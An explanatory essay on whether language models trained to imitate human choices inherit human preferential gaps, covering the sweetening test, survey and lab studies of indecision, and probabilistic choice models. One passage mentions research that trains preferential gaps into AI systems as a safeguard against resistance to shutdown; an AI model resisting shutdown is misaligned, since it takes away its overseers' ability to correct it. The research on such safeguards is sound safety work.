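# Does AI trained to imitate human choices inherit human preferential gaps?

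## What a preferential gap is and what imitation training copies

A preferential gap is a lack of preference between two options that persists after a small improvement to either one. Someone choosing between becoming an accountant and becoming a clown may prefer neither, and may still prefer neither if the accountant's salary rises slightly. In decision theory, this differs from indifference, where any improvement to one option, however small, makes the person prefer it. Standard economic models exclude gaps by assuming that a person always either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them.

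Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn by imitating what people have written, including many of their choices. If people have preferential gaps, a model that imitates them might end up with the same gaps, or with a ranking that no person held. The difference matters because, as *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) notes, practitioners already use language models to simulate survey respondents, help with peer review and answer ethical questions. If the people in a survey cannot rank two options but the model that stands in for them always picks the same one, whoever runs the survey will record a preference that none of those people had.

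### Preference, indifference and the sweetening test

An agent weakly prefers X to Y if it likes X at least as much as Y. *There are no coherence theorems*, a 2023 essay by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, uses this relation to define the other terms. An agent strictly prefers X to Y if it weakly prefers X to Y but not Y to X. It is indifferent between them if it weakly prefers each to the other, and it has a preferential gap if it weakly prefers neither to the other. An agent's preferences are complete if it has no gaps, which means that for every pair of options it either strictly prefers one or is indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes completeness as a useful assumption in economics and elsewhere, but adds that in many everyday cases people neither have complete preferences nor need them. For example, a shopper who has found the best of five coats has no reason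 to rank the other four.

A person who reports no preference between two options may be indifferent or may have a preferential gap. Thornley tells these apart by sweetening one option, which means making it slightly but clearly better. For example, someone with no preference between two pots of ten dollars will prefer the first if it holds eleven dollars instead, so they were indifferent between the original pots.

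Let A be a Fabergé egg and B the return of the person's long-lost wedding album, and suppose the person prefers neither. Add a dollar to the egg and call the result A+. The person may well still prefer neither A+ nor B, because a dollar doesn't settle how a jewelled egg compares with an album of wedding photographs. But they would readily choose A+ over A. These three comparisons make up the sweetening test.

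| Comparison | Indifferent between A and B | Preferential gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A (egg) against B (album) | no preference | no preference |
| A+ (egg and a dollar) against B (album) | prefers A+ | no preference |
| A+ (egg and a dollar) against A (egg) | prefers A+ | prefers A+ |

Comparing A+ with A shows whether the person notices the dollar and cares about it. If they didn't, A+ would do no better than A against the album, even if the person had no preferential gap.

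A single small improvement that leaves the person undecided is enough to show a gap. An improvement that does produce a preference is weaker evidence that there is no gap, because a smaller one might have left the person undecided. Human gaps also have a limited size. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) writes that he lacks a preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still lacks one when the mint has chocolate chips, though he prefers mint with chips to plain mint. If the mint had raisins, he would prefer the pistachio.

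No single scale of numbers can represent the choices in the right-hand column of the table. Suppose equal numbers mean no preference and a higher number means the option is preferred. Then the egg and the egg with the dollar must both have the same number as the album, but the egg with the dollar must also have a higher number than the egg. Thornley concludes that such numbers are an inadequate way to represent these choices, which he considers perfectly ordinary.

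Philosophers disagree about how to explain such cases. Some hold that the options are incomparable, and others that the comparison is vague. Ruth Chang holds that the options stand in a fourth relation, being "on a par". Donald Regan holds that a fully rational person would only be uncertain which ranking is correct. Raleigh sets out these positions in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* and points out that the three comparisons don't imply a gap without a further assumption. The assumption is that if A+ beats A, and the person is indifferent between A and B, then A+ beats B. A defender of completeness could reject it, accept all three comparisons, and maintain that the person is indifferent between egg and album.

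A behavioural definition avoids most of this, and it suits AI systems because anyone can count their choices. In Thornley's version, an agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would always choose X over Y. It lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. His later post *The shutdown problem* defines indifference as a lack of preference that every sweetening or worsening turns into a preference. Anyone whose choices follow the right-hand column then has a gap by definition, and Raleigh's problem does not arise. "Preference" has this behavioural meaning from here on.

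The behavioural definition does not require an even split. Someone who would take the egg on 70 occasions out of 100 lacks a preference just as much as someone who would take it on 50. For language models, "every time" has to be relaxed to "nearly every time", because a model normally gives at least a tiny probability to every possible output. The choice of cut-off is partly arbitrary.

Some authors instead define lacking a preference as sticking with whatever one already has. Thornley objects that many choices have no obvious status quo. Responding to a question typed into a chatbot is usually such a choice. He also rejects the argument that an agent's preferences must be complete because it always has to choose something. A person pressed to choose between the egg and the album will name one, but that answer doesn't show how an extra dollar would have affected their preference, which is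 what distinguishes indifference from a gap.

### How imitation training works

Imitation training, also called behavioural cloning, trains a model to predict what a person did in a given situation. The model takes a situation as input, such as an offer of either the egg or the album, and outputs a probability for each possible choice, such as 0.6 for the egg and 0.4 for the album. The training data record what a person, called the demonstrator, actually chose. If she took the album, the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the album more probable in that situation. The egg becomes less probable because the probabilities must add up to one.

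The size of the correction depends on a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. Here the penalty is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. If she had taken the egg, it would have been −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. The program repeats this over a huge number of examples. When demonstrators in the same situation choose differently, some examples raise the model's probability for the egg and others lower it, so it ends up somewhere between zero and one.

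A language model learns in the same way from text, where the situation is the text so far and the choice is the next token (a word or part of a word). A person's preferential gap can appear in the training data as inconsistent choices or as a written statement that they cannot decide. If a record contains only the choice, the model has no direct evidence of whether the demonstrator was certain, torn or choosing at random.

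To produce an answer, a program must turn the model's probabilities into one output. Sampling draws an output at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a model with 0.6 on the egg names the egg in about six runs out of ten. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. At a temperature of zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

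Developers usually train a chatbot further after the imitation stage. Preference optimisation uses human comparisons of outputs to make the model more likely to produce the kind people prefer. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Either method could change any preferential gaps the model acquired through imitation.

One output reveals little about the probabilities behind it, so researchers ask a model the same question many times. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang and Diggans (2026) did this with nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using questions about preferences in air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Each model's most probable answers stabilised quickly, and the overall findings held when they changed the temperature, switched to greedy decoding or altered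 the prompt. However, the models disagreed substantially, even about which answers were most probable, and the choice of model affected the results more than the wording of the question did.

### Three things that inheriting a gap could mean

A model might reproduce human choice frequencies on the sweetening test. Suppose that people in some group choose the egg over the album half the time, the egg with the dollar over the album about half the time, and the egg with the dollar over the plain egg almost always. A model that gives roughly the same three probabilities has copied the group's behaviour. This meaning of "inheriting a gap" is the closest to what imitation training aims at, and to check it a researcher has to compare the model with actual people, because a model that is consistent with itself may still not match them. The nine models that Huang and Diggans studied were each stable,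 but where two disagree about the most probable answer, at most one can match a given group of people.

A model might instead reproduce human deferral. People who cannot rank two options often abstain, ask for more information, hand the decision to someone else or flip a coin. Forced choices, which allow only A or B, cannot reveal whether a model does the same. A chatbot could choose the egg in half of its runs and never say it is undecided. The models in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) almost never answered "can't decide" when the preferences in the prompt left two bundles unranked. Conversely, a chatbot could say that both options have merits but pick the album every time a user insists on an answer.

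The most demanding reading is that the model has a gap of its own, meaning a stable disposition that passes the sweetening test across different wordings, orders and occasions. The disposition must be stable because mixed choices can have trivial causes. For example, if a model always picks the option listed first and a researcher shuffles the order, it will split evenly between the egg and the album, and between the egg with the dollar and the album. It fails the test only because it also splits evenly between the egg with the dollar and the plain egg. A model that follows the order only in close calls would pass all three comparisons, even though anyone who knew the order could predict every answer.

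Mixed choices can also come from a mixture of rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* describes an experiment in which a language model had to choose between pairs of items from a fixed set. Several competing orderings predicted its choices better than a single ordering did. Two such orderings could agree that the egg with the dollar beats the plain egg but disagree about whether the album beats both. A model that sometimes followed one ordering and sometimes the other would lack a preference between egg and album on the behavioural definition, even though each ordering is complete.

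A model's preferential gap may not come from people. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, deliberately train certain gaps into AI systems as a safeguard against resistance to shutdown. So to show that a model inherited a gap, a researcher has to find the gap and trace it to the human data.

### The dispute over whether the pattern is natural

Thornley's 2023 essay contributed to an argument on internet forums about whether a capable AI system would have preferential gaps at all. One critic described the behaviour as choosing A or B with probability 0.5 each, A+ or B with probability 0.5 each, and A+ over A with probability 1. The critic found this combination unlikely and unnatural for an advanced system. Such a system would compare the egg and the album until it had worked out which was more valuable, because the extra computation would take few resources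 and the decisions that worry safety researchers have high stakes. The system would also need some way to choose between the options. A programmer could build in a coin flip, but the critic expected the system to use learned rules of thumb, which might favour one option even if nothing in training encouraged it. In the comments under *There are no coherence theorems*, another reader called completeness "quite reasonable" and asked for a concrete example of a powerful and useful system that lacks it.

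A different objection, to the example itself, was that people cannot predict how much they would value the egg or the album, so a dollar is too small to sway them, though it would decide the choice if they had perfect information. The reply was that this is a strong claim about every possible agent, and that it looks doubtful for ice cream, where people know quite well what they are choosing between.

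The main answer to the critics is that humans are generally intelligent and, on experimental evidence, seem to have gaps. One participant called completeness "actually crazy" as a description of real agents, which have limited computing power and use some of it on every comparison. Another suggested that closing some gaps might take a hundred times as much thought, and that an agent that closed them arbitrarily could end up with circular preferences and accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off. *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, a forum post on the same side, responds to the charge that gaps are unnatural by arguing that neither humans nor other animals maximise a single consistent utility, and that deep learning seems unlikely to produce systems that do.

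The human example shows that a capable agent can have preferential gaps, but not that an artificial agent is likely to, which is what the critic doubted. Imitation training weakens the critic's case. A language model under ordinary sampling already produces every output by a random draw, so nobody has to deliberately add the coin flip that the critic imagined. To show the pattern, the model only needs to learn a middling probability of choosing the egg over the album, with or without the dollar added to the egg, and a probability near one of choosing the egg with the dollar over the egg alone. If human choices in the training data follow this pattern, learning to predict them pushes the model towards it. A steady 70 to 30 split would also satisfy the definition, which is less strict than the critic's even splits.

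The objection is stronger against systems that do more than imitate. A model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers can weigh the egg against the album until one comes out ahead, as the critic described. Thornley grants that standard reinforcement learning may produce agents that choose the same way every time, because at least one of the best possible strategies in that setting involves no randomness. His training proposal therefore changes the setting so that the agent gets less reward for repeating a choice and cannot observe or remember what it chose before.

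## How people behave when they cannot rank two options

A model trained to imitate people can pick up a preferential gap only if the gap shows in what people say or choose. Philosophers who write about such gaps have mostly relied on their own intuitions about examples. In *Hard cases of comparison*, Messerli and Reuter (2016) instead ran the sweetening test on members of the public.

### Careers and extra holidays

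The participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small fees for online tasks. In one group, 99 people imagined choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as an artist, and said whether the law career was better, worse or neither. They next compared law plus two extra holidays with art, and then law plus the holidays with law alone. Another group of 97 answered the same three questions about careers at two law firms that differed only in name.

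Of the 99 people who compared law with art, 42 ranked neither career higher. When the law career came with two extra holidays, 33 of those 42 (78.6%) still ranked neither higher, and the other nine chose law. In the group that compared two law firms, only 9.8% of the people who had ranked neither firm higher stayed undecided when one firm offered the extra holidays, and 84.7% chose that firm. Most people comparing the two firms had been indifferent, unlike most of those undecided between law and art.

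A second study offered people a choice between going out with friends and doing sports. At first 41 people preferred neither, and 60% of them still preferred neither when a dollar was added to one option. When the choice was between two fitness clubs, 77.4% of the undecided took the club that came with the dollar.

The results were less clear when people compared the sweetened option with the original. Among those who had stayed undecided through both earlier questions, 60.6% (20 of 33) in the career study and 70.8% in the leisure study said that the sweetened option was better. The career figure is not statistically distinguishable from an even split. So only 20 of the 99 people who compared law with art gave all three answers that indicate a gap. The other 13 undecided people said that law with two more holidays was neither better nor worse than law without them. Messerli and Reuter suggest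 that some of them had stopped paying attention, some wanted to look consistent, and some thought two holidays too little to matter.

Reuter and Messerli followed this up in *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice* (2017). They asked people to name two drinks, two events or two courses of study that they could not rank, and then offered a 5% discount on one of the two. Among those who still could not choose, 6 of 21 preferred the discounted drink to the same drink at full price, as did 3 of 14 for events and 17 of 29 for courses. When a separate sample of 103 people saw only this last comparison, between 85% and 91% preferred the discounted option. People were therefore much less likely to say they preferred a discount just after treating it as irrelevant.

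Reuter and Messerli attribute the difference between drinks and courses to the importance of the decision. To test this, they asked people to name two countries they could not rank, then offered an extra dollar a week for living in one of them. Of those still undecided after this offer, 33% preferred getting the extra dollar to not getting it when the stay lasted one year, and 52% did when it lasted 25 years. That difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

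Data from people who each answered a single question would probably show the full pattern of a preferential gap. In transcripts where one person answers all three questions in a row, the sweetener would often make no difference to any of the answers. A language model could therefore learn either pattern, depending on how the questions are arranged in its training data.

The undecided people may also have had a ranking that they could not identify. For example, they might have been unsure how a career in art would turn out. Messerli and Reuter reply that people know well enough what sport or an outing with friends is like, and the leisure study still gave a similar result. They also find it implausible that the two options were just too close in value to rank, because most people remained undecided after one option improved. This second reply is weaker, because someone who cannot tell whether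 law is worth ten holidays more than art or ten holidays less will probably still be undecided after one option gains two.

All these answers are hypothetical, and the groups of undecided people are small. Nobody faced the same choice repeatedly, so the studies show that people report gaps, but not how often each person would pick law if they had to choose many times.

### How large an improvement closes a gap

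In a third study by Messerli and Reuter, 155 people compared a career as a lawyer with a career as an architect, and 71 of them ranked neither higher. The researchers asked these 71 how many additional holidays one of the two professions would have to offer before they chose it. The average answer was 9.14 overall, 11.42 for people asked about law and 7.03 for people asked about architecture. Adding the last two averages suggests a gap about 18 holidays wide, although different people answered the two questions. The answer scale stopped at 21 and did not let people say that no number would be enough, so the gap may be wider.

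Messerli and Reuter used the same answers to work out what kind of gap this was. They reasoned that if law and architecture were strictly incomparable, people would choose one of them only for the sake of the holidays, so those who cared most about holidays should need the fewest. They found almost no correlation between the two (r = −0.07) and concluded that people saw the careers as roughly comparable.

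To copy this behaviour, a model would have to treat two extra holidays as making little difference, and favour law more and more as the number rises towards 20. A model that stayed undecided however many holidays came with the law career would match people no better than one that began to favour law at the first extra holiday.

### Gambles and gift cards with real stakes

Economists have looked for gaps in choices that affect what participants receive. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, gave 639 people pairs of gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day three days later would be a verb. One gamble paid $9 if the word was not a verb and $11 if it was. Another paid $14 or $2. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank them exactly the same, or say they did not know how to rank them. The researchers used the answers to predict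 which of two new gambles each person would prefer, and paid bonuses according to that prediction. The prediction ignored every "don't know" answer, so people who were unsure had a reason to say so.

About 40% of participants said "don't know" at least once, but these answers made up only about 3% of all comparisons, and about 7% among the people who ever gave one. Participants also distinguished gaps from indifference. When both gambles in a pair were identical, 93% ranked them the same and under 1% said they did not know. "Don't know" was more common for gambles with very different payoffs, and "exactly the same" was more common for gambles with similar ones. In a further experiment, Nielsen and Rigotti withheld some payoffs and wrote others as complicated sums, and 76% of people then reported at least one gap.

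One explanation for these gaps is that people have no single probability in mind. In a model by the economist Truman Bewley, a person considers a range of probabilities and prefers one gamble only if it is better under all of them. Suppose someone thinks the chance of a verb is between 0.3 and 0.4 and cares only about average winnings. At 0.3, the $9/$11 gamble is worth $9.60 and the $14/$2 gamble $10.40. At 0.4, they are worth $9.80 and $9.20, so the person cannot rank them. Adding 50 cents to both payoffs of the first gamble raises its value to $10.10 and $10.30, but it is still worth more than the second only at 0.4. Adding a full dollar raises its value to $10.60 and $10.80, which is more than the second gamble is worth anywhere in the range, so the gap closes somewhere between 50 cents and a dollar.

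Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, designed choices that people with incomplete preferences would make differently from people with complete ones. About half of the participants chose as a version of Bewley's model predicts. Cettolin and Riedl found that mistakes and distorted probabilities could not explain the pattern.

But unclear probabilities cannot be the whole explanation. When Nielsen and Rigotti told new participants the exact odds, 37% reported a gap, compared with 39% of the earlier participants. They conclude that the main cause is people's uncertainty about their own tastes, such as how much risk they are willing to take.

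Nielsen and Rigotti also gave each person the same gambles with only two possible answers, and this forced choice made people less consistent. People violated transitivity, for example by choosing X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, in 4.0% of the cases checked, compared with 1.7% for strict preferences when they could decline to rank the gambles. Under forced choice, participants also reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had stated when other answers were available. These reversals clustered on the pairs that other participants had said they could not rank, with a correlation of about 0.8. If every reversal counts as a hidden gap, 98% of participants had at least one, but some reversals may be noise.

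The share of people who show a gap also depends heavily on the method. Nielsen and Rigotti's review of earlier work includes experiments in which about 10% of people showed indecision and one in which 87% marked some preference as unsure. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, by Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, participants chose among real goods, and some could pay a small cost to defer. By Nielsen and Rigotti's account, 35% did so at least once. People who could defer also made more consistent choices than those who had to choose.

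In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2026), a later study by one of the same researchers, participants worked through 50 menus of gift cards and could select as many items as they liked from each. One group had to select something, while the other could put off the choice at a small cost. An earlier version, *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021), explains the incentives. At the end, the experimenter drew one menu at random. Participants who had selected only some of its items could then pick one of those, but participants who had selected everything received a random item. Anyone who liked some items less than others therefore had a reason not to select everything.

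These richer answers can separate indifference from a gap. Suppose a person takes the best item on a menu and defers if there is no best item. Given two items, this person will select both if indifferent and defer if there is a gap. Another person might select every item that nothing else on the menu beats. This person selects both items in either case, so the difference appears only when the menu includes a third item that beats one of them. For example, suppose the menu has the egg, the album and the egg with a dollar. A person who is indifferent between the egg and the album selects only the egg with the dollar, while a person with a gap also selects the album.

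Ordinary utility maximisation, which assumes complete preferences, fitted 33% of Gerasimou's participants reasonably well and better than the other models he tested. Models with incomplete preferences were the best fit for another 22%, and no model fitted the remaining 45% well. An AI trained on choices like these would be copying a mixture of people with complete preferences, people with preferential gaps, and people whose choices follow no pattern Gerasimou could identify.

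### Kidney patients and a coin

People have a further reason to avoid choosing when the decision is a moral one. In *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020), participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They knew each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of dependent children, and that the patient who went without would probably die within a year. All participants saw the same 15 pairs of patients. One group of 62 could choose either patient or flip a coin, while another group of 60 had to choose a patient.

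In every pair, both groups favored the same patient. The group that could choose a coin flip gave 581 answers for the more popular patient, 74 for the less popular one, and 275 for the coin. The group that had to choose a patient gave 751 and 149. Dropping the coin flips from the first group's answers predicts that the less popular patients will get 11.3% of the forced choices, and splitting the flips evenly predicts 22.7%. The actual share was 16.6%, and McElfresh and colleagues rejected both rules statistically. Their test treats all 1,830 answers as independent, although each person gave 15, so it somewhat overstates the certainty.

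If the two groups were otherwise alike, the totals imply that people who would have flipped the coin chose the less popular patient about 29% of the time when they had to choose. So they still favoured the more popular patient, but less strongly than people who had made up their minds. The 29% is an average, and the rate varied widely between pairs.

| Pair | Answers with the coin available (more popular, less popular, coin) | Less popular patient's share, coin flips dropped | Coin flips split evenly | Forced choice |
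|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 581, 74, 275 | 11.3% | 22.7% | 16.6% |
| Pair 2 | 48, 2, 12 | 4.0% | 12.9% | 16.7% |
| Pair 5 | 37, 0, 25 | 0% | 20.2% | 15.0% |
| Pair 10 | 22, 5, 35 | 18.5% | 36.3% | 10.0% |

With about 60 people in each group, chance could explain a difference of a few answers, as in pair 2, but it is a poor explanation for pair 10. In that pair, more than half of the people who could flip a coin did so, yet 54 of the 60 people who had to choose picked the same patient. The people who flipped a coin were evidently not torn evenly between the patients.

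### Why people flip the coin

McElfresh and colleagues turned several explanations of indecision into mathematical models. In each model, a patient i has a value u(i), and a threshold λ determines when flipping a coin becomes attractive. The person scores each of the three possible answers (one patient, the other patient, or the coin flip), and the probability of an answer is proportional to e raised to its score.

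In the model based on small differences, choosing patient i over patient j has a score of u(i) − u(j), choosing j has a score of u(j) − u(i), and flipping the coin has a score of λ. Suppose i is worth 0.3 more than j and λ is 0.5. The person then chooses i with probability 36%, j with probability 20%, and the coin with probability 44%. If a slight sweetening of i raises the difference to 0.4, the probabilities become 39%, 18% and 43%, so the coin is still the most likely answer.

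Other models explain indecision by how desirable the options are. People may avoid choosing when both patients seem like poor candidates, or when both seem so deserving that turning either away is painful. In the conflict model, people flip the coin unless one patient is better in every respect. McElfresh and colleagues also included a model they considered counterintuitive, in which people flip when they value one patient much more than the other.

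Only some of these models produce a full preferential gap. The table covers the case where a person flips the coin between A and B, and still flips it when A+ replaces A. It shows what each model implies, without random noise, when that person compares A+ with A. It also shows how many people in a second, larger study each model fitted best.

| Explanation | The person flips the coin when | A+ against A | Best fit for (of 106 people) |
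|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference | the values are close | coin | 29 |
| Large difference | the values are far apart | chooses A+ | 11 |
| Both undesirable | both values are low | coin | 8 |
| Both desirable | both values are high | coin | 22 |
| Conflict | neither patient is at least as good in every respect | chooses A+ | 0 |

The last row assumes that λ is slightly below zero. With a higher threshold, even A+ would not be far enough ahead of A.

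In the second study, 132 people judged 40 randomly generated pairs each and could flip a coin. The researchers set aside 26 people who never did. No model was best overall. A small neural network, included for comparison, fitted 30 people best, and two simpler baselines fitted six others best.

The conflict model is the closest to the usual explanation of a preferential gap, in which each option is better in some way, and it did not fit anyone's answers best. This is some evidence against treating every coin flip as a sign of a preferential gap. But the researchers fitted each person's model to only 20 answers, and random pairs will rarely have included a patient and a slightly improved copy of that patient. The study therefore hardly tested the comparison on which the models' predictions differ most.

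People may also flip a coin because they think it is fair. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who need a kidney and are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. When participants had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. The lighter drinker is a slightly improved version of the other patient, so someone with a preferential gap who cared about drinking would choose that patient. A person who flips may think that one drink should not decide who lives. Reuter and Messerli's results are also evidence against treating coin flips as a sign of preferential gaps, because their participants found a coin toss about as acceptable whether or not a small discount settled the choice.

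### What forced-choice records leave out

Forced-choice records do not show who would rather have flipped a coin. For pair 10, a model that accurately imitated the forced answers would give the more popular patient a probability of 90%. A model that accurately imitated people who could also choose a coin flip would give that patient 35%, the less popular patient 8% and the coin flip 56%.

The missing answers can change a collective decision too. McElfresh and colleagues describe a vote in which X beats Y by 10 to 6. If the same 16 people can also answer "undecided", 4 choose X, 5 choose Y and 7 choose "undecided". Y then wins if the analyst drops the undecided votes or splits them evenly. Six of X's original ten votes came from people who would rather have answered "undecided", but the first count doesn't show this.

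Records of forced choices also usually omit the width of a gap, because each person sees a pair only once and nobody gradually improves one option to find the point at which the person prefers it. The records may still contain signs of indecision, since people choose less consistently between options they find hard to rank. But a noisy, complete ranking can also produce inconsistent choices, so inconsistency alone does not show that anyone had a gap.

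## What choice frequencies can tell a model about gaps and indifference

People often decide differently when they face the same choice more than once. A model can learn choice frequencies from their answers, meaning how often people pick one option over the other. How much these frequencies reveal about preferential gaps depends on which pairs of options they cover.

### Why an ideal imitator copies frequencies

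Suppose people choose between the egg and the album many times and take the egg in a share p of cases, while a model gives the egg a probability of q. Averaging the logarithmic penalty from imitation training over all these choices gives the cross-entropy loss:

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The slope of this curve is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the loss is lowest when q equals p. A model with enough data, and enough flexibility to give each situation its own probability, will therefore give the egg the same share that people gave it. The same holds for more than two options.

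For example, if people take the egg 60% of the time, a model that gives it a probability of 0.6 has an average loss of 0.673. The loss is 0.693 for a model that gives it 0.5, and 1.85 for one that treats the majority's choice as nearly certain, at 0.99. This objective doesn't reward a model for turning a split in people's choices into a ranking.

The only fact about people in the formula is p. Two groups that take the egg equally often for different reasons produce the same curve with the same lowest point, so training on their choices produces the same ideal model. Their reasons can affect the model only by changing how often they make other choices or what text comes before this one. If someone writes "I honestly can't decide" and then names the egg, the model treats that as a different situation with its own choice frequencies.

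Real models fall short of this ideal because most situations in their training data occur only once. They have to estimate the probability that someone chooses the egg over the album from choices between other things, and the estimate depends on which choices the model treats as similar.

### What an even split leaves open

Suppose that people take the egg over the album exactly half the time. They may be indifferent and pick at random, have a preferential gap and pick at random, or click a button without reading the question. In all three cases p = 0.5, so the ideal imitator predicts 0.5. A model that has learned nothing about eggs or albums may also predict 0.5, because only that prediction guarantees a loss of at most 0.693, whatever people choose.

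This problem predates language models. The philosopher Donald Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak considered treating every inconsistent answer as indifference, but warned in 1959 that this would probably "make indifference all-pervasive". *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) quotes their warning and argues that careful, theory-guided methods can avoid this result.

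The full sweetening test distinguishes between the three explanations. In the table, A is the egg, A+ is the egg with a dollar, and B is the album. The figures assume that people with a clear preference still choose the other option by mistake 5% of the time.

| Explanation | A over B | A+ over B | A+ over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference between A and B | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Answers at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
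| Preferential gap between A and B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, analyse a version of the bottom row without slips, in which the third figure is 1. A person with a complete ranking who randomises only among the options she ranks highest could not choose this way. The two even splits would mean that she ranks both eggs equal to the album, and therefore to each other, yet she always takes the improved one. Ok and Tserenjigmid find it much more reasonable to suppose that someone who chooses this way is indecisive about the album but certain how the two eggs compare.

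Their test considers only whether an option has any chance of being chosen, so it is unreliable when people make mistakes. If the third figure is 0.95, every option is sometimes chosen over every other, and the test allows the conclusion that the person is indifferent between all of them. Anyone using real data therefore needs a cut-off, such as counting an option as never chosen if people choose it less than 10% of the time. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) develops versions of these tests with an adjustable threshold.

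Ok and Tserenjigmid also consider a person with a complete ranking who occasionally tries something she ranks lower. Slips affect this explanation less, because it depends on the sizes of the probabilities. Under their definition, someone who experiments takes her favourite most often, so if she chooses evenly in two of the pairs, all three options must again be equal in her ranking. If she takes the improved egg over the plain one 95% of the time, and also takes it more often when all three options are available, experimentation cannot explain her choices.

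### Why one score per option cannot produce the pattern

The earlier argument that no single scale of numbers fits these choices also works for probabilities. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to analyse comparisons, gives each option X one score s(X) and sets

P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(X) − s(Y))).

If P(A over B) is 0.5, the egg and the album must have the same score. If P(A+ over A) is 0.95, the improved egg must score ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19, or about 2.94, more than the plain egg. It must then score 2.94 more than the album too, so people would choose it over the album 95% of the time. But they chose it over the album only half the time, so no set of scores can produce all three figures.

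The model would still be wrong if the figures were slightly off. If the true share choosing the egg over the album were 45%, the egg would score 0.20 less than the album, and the model would still predict that the improved egg beats the album 94% of the time.

Changing the formula does not help either, as long as the probability depends only on the two scores and rises with the first. An even split means the egg and the album have equal scores, so replacing one with the other in a comparison changes nothing, and the improved egg must do equally well against both. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) calls this class of models "Simple Scalability" and notes that it includes logit and probit, two of the most widely used choice models. Reward models also usually give each output a single score, so this proof matters for training on preference comparisons.

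A language model that imitates choices is not limited in this way, even though it computes its probabilities with a very similar formula. It assigns each possible next token a number called a logit and converts the logits into probabilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that within a single question this is the same as a standard economic model in which each answer has a fixed value plus random noise. But the logits depend on the whole prompt, so the improved egg can have one logit when the alternative is the album and another when the alternative is the plain egg. To store the pattern, the model needs logit differences of 0, 0 and 2.94 in three different prompts, and these differences don't have to be consistent with one another.

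Buchanan and Foster's experiments show that logits do shift with the prompt. They asked twelve language models to choose between investments that differed in expected return and risk. Moving an investment to another position in the list could change how much a model valued it. Adding a third investment that was plainly worse could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two, although its ranking stayed relatively stable. These shifts affected a model's choices only when it was close to indifferent. Irrelevant changes to the prompt can therefore distort the sweetening test for gaps, because the test relies on near-even splits, which such changes affect most.

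Buchanan and Foster also report a "completeness" index, but it measures only the probability that the model answers with one of the labels on the menu. A model that split evenly between A and B in every comparison would get a perfect score, whether or not it had a ranking.

A model that can store the pattern won't necessarily learn it. A network might instead learn something like an overall value for each object and use it in every comparison, because this works well for most choices. This shortcut would do badly on the sweetening test. If people split evenly between the improved egg and the album, a model that gives the egg a probability of 0.95 adds 0.83 to its average loss on that question, on top of the 0.69 that even a perfect imitator would have. But training will do little to correct the shortcut if the data rarely set a slightly improved option against a very different one, because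 the extra loss arises only on such questions.

### The rival explanation: unlike things are harder to compare

The pattern rules out a single score with equal noise in every comparison. People with a complete ranking might still produce it if they find some comparisons harder than others. For example, an egg and a wedding album are harder to compare than two eggs that differ by a dollar.

Economists have known examples like this since the 1950s. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) attributes one to L. J. Savage. A child who cannot choose between a bicycle and a pony still hesitates when the bicycle comes with a bell, but immediately takes the bicycle with the bell over the same bicycle without it.

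He and Natenzon explain such cases with a family of models in which every option has a single value, but the difference between two values counts for less when the options are hard to compare. One version is

P(x over y) = Φ((u(x) − u(y)) / σ(x, y)),

where u is the value of an option, σ measures the difficulty of the comparison, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns any number into a probability and turns zero into one half. Suppose the egg and the album are both worth 0 and the improved egg is worth 0.1. Let σ be 0.06 for the two eggs and 3 for either egg against the album. The improved egg then beats the plain egg with probability Φ(1.67), about 0.95, but beats the album with probability Φ(0.033), about 0.51. This person has a complete ranking, and her choices look almost exactly like a preferential gap.

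Tversky and Russo ran an experiment, described by He and Natenzon, in which a similar pattern appeared even though the options had a correct ranking. Prison inmates in Michigan looked at pairs of rectangles and picked the one with the larger area. Two rectangles of different shapes had equal areas, and the inmates chose each half the time. A third was slightly larger than both. They picked it 85% of the time over the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time over the one with a different shape. The areas of two rectangles are always comparable, so the difficulty of a comparison can by itself weaken the effect of an improvement.

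Gambles for money gave the same result. Soltani, De Martino and Camerer adjusted a risky gamble and a safe one for each of 21 students until the student was about equally likely to choose either. The students then chose an improved version of the safe gamble over the original 95% of the time, but over the risky one only 78% of the time. In both experiments, the improvement moved the harder comparison well away from an even split. Under the formula above, the harder comparison was between two and two and a half times as difficult as the easier one.

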